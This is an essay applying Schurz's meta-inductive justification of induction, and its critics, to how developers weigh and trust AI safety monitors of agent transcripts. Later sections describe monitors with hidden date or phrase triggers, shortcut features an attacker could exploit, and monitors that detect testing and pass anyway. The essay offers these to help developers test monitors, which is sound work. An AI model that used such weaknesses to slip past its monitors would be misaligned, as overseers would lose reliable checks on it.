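*Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, a 2025 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, counts the appeal to bounded cognition among the serious challenges to the first step, along with expanding pools and non-convex losses. The limit applies to machines as well as to human minds, whose limits alone might seem an odd basis for an argument meant to hold in every possible world. In theory, one can combine all computable prediction methods into a single predictor whose logarithmic loss exceeds that of any one of them by at most a constant. But Sterkenburg explains that, by Putnam's argument, this predictor is not computable,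 so no machine could run it.

An infinite list of methods can also get a weaker guarantee if the starting weights are unequal. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the same learning rate as before, the bound for 10,000 transcripts is about 215 errors relative to the tenth method and 1,670 relative to the hundredth. If the learning rate falls at a suitable speed, the average regret relative to each method goes to zero, but no single bound holds for all of them.

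Sterkenburg himself worries less about infinity than about new methods joining the pool. People invent new methods all the time, and a rule that is optimal for the current pool might do badly against a later addition. In the abstract of *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* (2019), he concludes that the argument needs "a stronger dynamic notion" of optimality. He explains in a follow-up that this notion can deal with an expanding pool.

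Schurz's growth theorem is an answer to this demand, and a simple case shows how much such an answer can guarantee. When a new monitor arrives, the developer can treat it as if it had given the rule's own answers until then, so that it starts with what Schurz calls an attractivity of zero. The usual proof then limits the rule's regret relative to the new monitor since its arrival. With eleven monitors in all, 10,000 transcripts and a learning rate tuned to both numbers, the limit is about 110 errors.

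The dynamic guarantee is weakest when a much better monitor has just come out. It is useful if the newcomer has been there for 9,000 transcripts, but if the newcomer joins for only the last 1,000, the rule may make 110 more errors than the newcomer on those transcripts, a difference of 11 percentage points. Scoring the newcomer on stored transcripts would let it catch up faster, but its developers may have trained it on those transcripts, in which case its high score would not be a record of prediction.

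### Yes-or-no verdicts

The theorem applies only if the loss is convex and the answers can be averaged, as probabilities can. For yes-or-no verdicts, drawing a monitor at random preserves the bound on average, provided that the label doesn't depend on the current draw.

Schurz finds this proviso unacceptable in a solution to Hume's problem, because we can't rule out in advance that the world is arranged to produce the opposite of each prediction. He proposes using a group of predictors instead. If the monitors that flag a transcript hold 60.4% of the weight, 60 members of a group of 100 flag it and 40 approve it. The group's average loss then stays within half a percentage point of the weighted average's loss, even against an opponent who sees everything. Each member is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best method only if the members share their successes equally.

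Sterkenburg regards this as a less general and less elegant way of imitating a single predictor that gives probabilities. It also has a more practical fault for someone guarding an AI agent, because a command to delete a folder allows only one decision, so there is no average over 100 decisions to share. Random choice is the better option here. An attacker is a much weaker opponent than the one Schurz has in mind, and a developer can keep each draw secret. The guarantee then depends on a modest assumption about the world, that the random draw is secure.

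### The record has to be correct

Meta-induction also assumes that people have recorded past outcomes correctly. This assumption isn't circular, because it concerns the past, while Hume's problem concerns the future. But no theorem about regret supports the assumption.

Schurz asks that several independent observers confirm an outcome, since each of them can be mistaken. If nine reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 98% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, they are no better than one reviewer. Weather forecasting meets this requirement easily, because anyone can see whether it rained. AI evaluation is much further from meeting it, because language models often make the same mistakes and reviewers may see only the flagged transcripts.

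This is the argument's weakest premise for AI evaluators, because low regret means little if the AI that supplies the reference labels makes the same mistakes as one of the monitors.

### What the argument gives a developer

If the premises hold, Schurz's first step gives a developer a reason to prefer exponential weights, or another rule with a similar bound, to rules without one. This reason applies only to comparisons between rules that use the same pool, and only to the loss that the developer scored. The guarantee also becomes tight only after many cases. It is useful to a developer with ten monitors and thousands of labelled transcripts, but with 50 transcripts the bound is 15 percentage points, which is too loose to help much in choosing a rule.

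The argument does not support simply following the monitor with the best record. Suppose one monitor has made 30 fewer errors than each of nine others after 10,000 transcripts. At the learning rate of 0.043, it holds only 29% of the weight, so the other nine can outvote it when they agree. Sterkenburg makes the same point about science and its rivals, noting that a method can have the highest weight while its competitors together hold most of the total. The rule is sure to match the leader's verdict only when the lead is large. With 100 fewer errors than each of the other nine, the leader would hold 89% of the weight.

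A large lead is still no reason to discard the other monitors. Monitor D made 540 errors in 10,000 transcripts and monitor C made 600. Suppose the developer keeps only D, and on the next 10,000 transcripts D is always wrong and C is always right. The developer then ends up with 10,540 errors in total. If the developer had kept both monitors and used exponential weights, with a learning rate set for 20,000 transcripts, the total would be at most about 683 on average. The first 10,000 transcripts don't logically rule out such a reversal, and the theorem's guarantee covers this case only if C stays in the pool.

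Schurz says that the rule "forgets" methods that keep doing worse than the rule itself, meaning that their weights approach zero. The developer must still score these methods, because a method can regain its weight only if someone notices that it has improved. At the learning rate of 0.043, C would have about 8% as much weight as D after their first 10,000 transcripts, which is enough for C to recover.

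A developer may have other reasons to drop a monitor. If the cases are i.i.d. and a paired test shows that C is worse, the developer is unlikely to need C again, but Schurz's argument avoids assumptions about the future such as i.i.d. cases. Dropping a monitor also saves computing time. But a developer who audits transcripts at random can keep every monitor's record up to date by running the whole pool on only the audited transcripts.

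## Can a track record show that an evaluator is reliable?

A method is optimal if it is at least as accurate as every other method in its pool, and reliable if its accuracy on future cases is above a stated level. An evaluator can have either property without the other. The best monitor in a bad pool is optimal but not reliable. A monitor that is right 97% of the time may be reliable enough for the job, but it isn't optimal if another monitor in the pool is right 98% of the time.

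Schurz (2023, *In Search for Optimal Methods*) requires a reliable method to do better than random guessing, and grants that nobody can prove in advance that induction is reliable. A proof that assumes nothing about the future can't rule out a world in which fair coin tosses decide every label. A method can still be optimal in that world, because it only has to be what Schurz calls "the best of a bad lot".

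Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, adds that an optimal method may be only slightly better than guessing. A sensible person would then follow it but suspend judgement on whether its yes-or-no predictions are true. For example, a developer could use the flags from a monitor with 55% accuracy to decide which transcripts a person reads first, without assuming that the others are safe.

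### Schurz's second step

To justify object-induction as well, Schurz adds a second step to the optimality argument:

1. The optimality argument gives us reason to follow meta-induction.
2. So far, object-inductive methods have the better record. In many fields one of them has clearly beaten every non-inductive method, such as clairvoyance, and in no field has the reverse happened.
3. Meta-induction therefore favours object-inductive methods at present.
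4. So we have reason to go on favouring them.

Schurz argues that this isn't circular, because the first premise doesn't rest on induction's past success. The conclusion does depend on the evidence, so the same argument would favour clairvoyants if they had the better record.

The parallel argument for AI evaluators starts from a record such as that of monitors C and D, which made 600 and 540 errors on the same 10,000 transcripts. It gives the developer a reason to favour D over C. Stronger claims about D need more premises:

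| Claim | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| D made fewer errors than C | Correct reference labels |
| Favouring D is a reasonable policy now | The optimality argument, and a lead large enough to give D most of the weight |
| D will err on at most 6% of next month's transcripts | A reason to think that they will resemble the labelled ones |
| D will err on at most 6% for as long as it is in use | An account of why D is accurate and what could change that |

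The second row needs a large lead because a reason to follow a weighted combination isn't by itself a reason to follow its leading member. Henderson argues, on related grounds, that Schurz's second step depends on an untenable "approximation condition". In reply, Schurz (2023) concedes that her condition is too strong to be plausible, but says that a much weaker one is enough.

### From the next case to the next year

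Sterkenburg objects that meta-induction supports object-induction only for now and only for the next prediction, and doesn't show that object-induction is a good procedure in general. A developer who chooses a monitor by past accuracy has the same problem, because the monitor usually stays in use for months.

Schurz accepts the first restriction. His justification always depends on the evidence so far, and later evidence could overturn it, as it could overturn a scientific theory. He takes the second restriction more seriously and proposes a way to remove it.

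He proposes scoring forecasts of the distant future as well as of the next event. This can be done with existing data, because a method can "predict" past events from still earlier ones, provided that nobody used the later events to design it. For example, a developer with labelled transcripts from each month of a year can use January's to estimate a monitor's accuracy in December, then check the estimate against December's. If estimates made many months ahead turn out as well as estimates for the following month, the record supports forecasting further ahead. But the longest forecasts can be checked the fewest times. A year contains 11 pairs of months that are one month apart, six that are six months apart and only one that is 11 months apart.

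Schurz wants to justify "exchangeable" forecasts, which depend on how often something has happened but not on the order. Laplace's rule of succession produces such forecasts. If a monitor was right on k of n transcripts, the rule puts the chance that it is right on the next one at (k + 1)/(n + 2). For three correct verdicts out of four, that is 67%, whichever verdict was wrong.

A forecast from Laplace's rule is sensible only if the order of right and wrong verdicts doesn't matter. Monitor K was right on 5,000 transcripts and then wrong on the next 5,000. The rule gives a 50% chance that its next verdict is right, the same as for a monitor whose 5,000 errors are scattered at random among 10,000 transcripts. But anyone who looked at the order would expect K to be wrong again.

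Schurz therefore sets three conditions for believing an exchangeable forecast. The combined forecast that meta-induction recommends must have been approximately exchangeable in every test so far. There must have been many tests, covering different sequences of events and different distances into the future. And the pool of forecasters must be varied enough to reveal a change, so it must include some that always give a high probability to one outcome. Suppose an event's probability will jump from 10% to 90% in 50 rounds. A forecaster that relies on past frequencies will do badly at long range, but the weights will reflect this only if the pool contains a forecaster that does better.

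Schurz supports the last condition with a theorem about how quickly the weights of bad forecasters fall. In his example, an event has a 70% probability, and 100 forecasters compete. One predicts the observed frequency, and a rival does the same but is off by 20 percentage points in 40% of rounds. Schurz calculates that after 1,000 rounds the first has at least 11,638 times the rival's weight, but the correct ratio is about 18. Under squared error, being off by 0.2 adds an average loss of 0.2², or 0.04, but his proof also adds a term that should cancel, which makes it 0.124. His conclusion still holds, but it takes about 9,400 rounds to reach a ratio of 11,638.

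Schurz then applies meta-induction to the methods' success rates. If each method succeeds with a stable probability, meta-induction gives the best available estimate of how reliable each one is. He thinks this is consistent with his earlier concession, since he conceded only that reliability cannot be proved before there is evidence.

The meta-inductive argument comes closest here to giving a developer what they want, but it still provides an optimal estimate of reliability that may be far from the truth. After K's first 5,000 correct verdicts, Laplace's rule gives a 99.98% chance that its next verdict will be correct, just before K starts giving wrong ones.

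Schurz argues for adopting the estimate anyway because people have to act, and their beliefs should agree with the probabilities they act on. That is a fair point about someone who has to decide today, but a developer can often choose an action that depends less on the estimate, such as continuing to require a person's approval for another month.

Even if the method works, it supports claims only about the range of cases that people can test. Schurz calls these claims weak generalisations, and gives "all ravens are black" as an example. Strong generalisations, such as "all salt dissolves in water", are meant to hold forever. Both kinds have the same record of success, so the record can't justify moving from a weak generalisation to a strong one. That requires an explanation of why the pattern holds. Ravens are black because of genes that could mutate or be altered, whereas the solubility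 of salt follows from basic physics. A monitor's accuracy is much more like the colour of ravens, since a new agent or a determined attacker can change it.

### Two evaluators with the same record

Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits both "green" and "grue". The two descriptions therefore have the same record, but they predict different colours after that date.

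Suppose two monitors have given the same verdict on all 10,000 transcripts. From tomorrow, one will continue as before and the other will approve everything. Their losses so far are equal whatever the labels are, so a selection rule that uses only total losses cannot distinguish them. Such a change could happen if the second monitor's provider has scheduled an update for tonight.

The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji uses this puzzle against Schurz's second step. The method "predict as science does until today, and the opposite from tomorrow" has as good a record as science, so object-induction doesn't have the single best record. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* calls this the indetermination problem and concludes that the second step supports, at most, some member of a large group of tied methods.

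Schurz gives two replies. The first is that his claim covers only methods people have used, such as divination and astrology, and nobody has used a method that reverses tomorrow. This is reasonable as a remark about history, but it helps a developer less, because a monitor built to reverse its verdicts on a certain date would already be in use, with the same name and record as a sound one.

Shogenji's own solution is that anyone who adds a method that reverses tomorrow should also add those that reverse the day after, the day after that, and so on. With 100 such methods, one for each of the next 100 days, 99 agree with science about tomorrow, so science wins the vote. Schurz objects that this allows each method only one reversal. If methods may reverse any number of times, there are eight possible patterns for the next three days, and four of them disagree with science about tomorrow, so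 the vote is a tie. Schurz is right, so counting imaginary methods can't settle whether to trust science, because the result depends on which methods we choose to imagine.

One response is to prefer the simpler method. Shogenji appeals to Akaike's information criterion, which penalises a model for each number tuned to fit the data. A reversal date looks like one more such number, but Schurz replies that nobody tunes it to the data, since every future date fits the past equally well. Schurz has instead suggested leaving methods with a reversal date out of the pool because describing them takes a longer program. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* objects that this assumes simple methods will do better, which is the kind of inductive assumption the argument was meant to avoid. That objection is sound against a solution to Hume's problem, but a developer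 isn't trying to solve that problem and may use everything already known about how software behaves.

Shogenji also asks whether Schurz can accept the sceptical arguments against induction and still rely on induction's record. Schurz answers that those arguments rule out only a proof in advance that induction will work, while his second step depends on what people have observed. That answer works against the sceptic who says that induction might fail, but it doesn't help us choose between two methods that fit all the observations.

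Schurz's second, more substantial reply to the puzzle is that a developer can score only the basic methods, without listing every method that switches at some date. The developer can then use a rule, such as fixed share, that competes with the best sequence of basic methods. The average regret relative to that sequence shrinks to zero as long as the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of cases.

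With two monitors, the fixed-share bound is 18 percentage points for 100 switches in 10,000 transcripts and 6.6 points for 1,000 switches in a million. But if the best sequence switches once every ten transcripts on average, the bound stays at 45 points no matter how long the record is.

This rule keeps up when the best method changes occasionally. It doesn't help us choose which of the two tied monitors to trust tomorrow, because it shifts weight away from the bad one only after that monitor has started to make mistakes.

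### What earned the record?

Schurz's second step is about a class of methods, so we must specify which methods belong to it. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* calls this the identification problem. Object-induction predicts sunrises very well and stock prices badly. If we count only the fields where it works, our selection guarantees its good record, so the record is no longer an empirical finding.

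Schurz says that his account needs no sharp definition, since clear cases such as blind guessing are enough. That is true for scoring, which handles methods one at a time, but clear cases aren't enough to support a general claim about a class of methods, because whether the claim is true can depend on which unclear cases the class includes.

A developer can face the same problem with a single evaluator. Suppose the provider of monitor D replaced the model behind it after transcript 6,000. The old model erred on 3% of the first 6,000 transcripts and the new one on 9% of the last 4,000, making 540 errors in total. Monitor C erred on 6% throughout, making 600. D has the better record if the developer counts both models' errors. If the developer counts only those of the new model, which will judge the next transcript, C is the better choice, because it made 240 errors on the last 4,000 transcripts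 while D made 360.

The totals don't show which description the developer should use. To predict the next verdict, the developer should use the record of the exact combination of model, prompt and threshold that will give it. This makes records shorter, because every change starts a new one. A developer who wants to carry over part of the old record has to argue that the change didn't matter, for instance by running both versions on the same stored transcripts.

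### Which past cases count as evidence?

In *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction*, Pitts (2023) questions the claim that object-induction has the better record. More than half of the world's population belongs to religions that report successful prophecies or miracles. According to believers' records, prophecy has sometimes outperformed object-induction. A historian who assumes that nature is uniform will discard those reports as errors or fraud, and then find that object-induction has never failed. Pitts compares this to measuring a yardstick against itself, which shows it to be a yard long even if it is bent.

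An AI developer can do the same by accident. Suppose a monitor is 90% accurate, and the developer has experts check a random 500 of 10,000 transcripts but uses the monitor's own verdicts as the labels for the other 9,500. The monitor then has about 50 recorded errors, all among the checked transcripts, and appears to be 99.5% accurate. A perfect monitor's verdicts would differ from about 950 of the labels, so it would appear to be 90.5% accurate. The mistake is harder to notice when the labeling is informal, such as when a team dismisses a user's complaint because the monitor had passed the transcript.

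Schurz agrees that it is circular to reject a report because it conflicts with one's theory. He wants the record to consist of observations that don't depend on any of the competing methods. He also asks for independent witnesses and a shared language whose terms people can learn by being shown examples. In his view, reports of miracles fail because nobody has reproduced the events and no independent sources confirm them.

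That is a good answer about miracles, but how far it helps with AI evaluators depends on the label. "The agent deleted the folder" easily meets Schurz's standard, while "The agent was trying to deceive the user" meets it only if the developer first says what would count as an attempt. Two monitors may each be excellent by their own makers' definition of deception, and comparing their records will then mostly show whose definition the labels follow.

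Pitts also discusses methods that agree with science except once or twice. Meta-induction may never identify a real clairvoyant who makes very few predictions. Similarly, a specialist monitor might copy the general monitor on all but three transcripts and be right on those three. A specialist that guessed on them would have a one in eight chance of getting all three right, so about five of 40 guessing specialists would have this perfect record. A specialist that really can detect a rare danger might be indistinguishable from the lucky guessers for years.

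### Grounds for reliability beyond the record

Herodotus tells how King Croesus tested several oracles by asking what he was doing on a particular day. Delphi answered correctly that he was boiling a tortoise and a lamb. Croesus then asked Delphi whether to attack Persia, and was told that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and lost his own empire. Schurz accepts that the first test, if it really happened, would have been evidence that the oracle was reliable. But it was evidence about questions with one plain answer, and Croesus relied on it for a different kind of question.

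A developer can avoid this mistake by arguing that the new cases resemble the old ones in the respects that matter. The philosopher John Norton holds that every good induction is good because of facts of this kind. In one of his examples, Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystal form as barium chloride. Her inference was good because a substance generally has one characteristic crystal form, even though the inference had no long record of success behind it.

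For a monitor, the background facts might be that the monitor, the agent, and the agent's tools and permissions haven't changed. Such an argument doesn't have to cover every case. Suppose a monitor erred on 6% of 10,000 fresh transcripts, so that its true error rate on that source is at most about 7.4%, with 95% confidence. If the developer can show that no more than 5% of future transcripts will be of a new kind, and assumes the monitor gets all of those wrong, the overall error rate is at most about 12%. Each further percentage point of unfamiliar transcripts raises that limit by nearly a point.

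Such an argument may be mistaken. Schurz therefore advises that forecasters who believe they know which method suits their environment should add that method to the pool and keep using meta-induction over the whole pool.

Knowing how an evaluator works can support stronger conclusions about its reliability than its record does. If a simple program blocks every command that writes outside a project's folder, a programmer can read its code and see how it will treat commands that nobody has tried. Nobody can read a large language model this way, but partial knowledge can still rule out some failures, including the kind in a version of Goodman's puzzle, where a monitor starts judging differently on a certain date. If a model's parameters and settings are frozen and it keeps no memory between transcripts, its pattern of verdicts can change only if its inputs change. Such a monitor can't change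 on a certain date unless something in the transcript reveals the date. The developer can remove dates and version numbers, but the remaining content may still reveal the date, and a monitor could also react to a particular phrase.

It also matters why the monitor has been right. Suppose fraudulent payments in the labelled transcripts happen to come with long explanations. A monitor that checks the sums and one that flags long explanations may have the same record. If an attacker writes a short explanation, the monitor that checks the sums will probably still catch the fraud, but the other will miss it.

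The developer can find out by building a test that the second monitor would fail, such as fraudulent payments with short explanations and honest ones with long explanations. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a monitor relies on length. A monitor that relies on length would fail the test 90% of the time, and one that doesn't would fail it 5% of the time. If the monitor passes, the chance that it relies on length falls to about 2.6%. Testing it on another 10,000 ordinary transcripts, where the two kinds of monitor do equally well, would leave that chance at 20%.

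The developer can test for date triggers in the same way, by taking transcripts with known labels, changing every date to next year and checking whether the verdicts change. The test is easy to run, and a monitor with a simple date trigger would fail it, but one that can detect when it is being tested might still pass.

These calculations depend on estimates that no track record supplies, such as the 20% chance of the flaw and the 90% chance that the test reveals it. They also cover only the flaws that someone has thought of. A developer who has tested for length, dates and a dozen other shortcuts has good evidence against those but hardly any about others.
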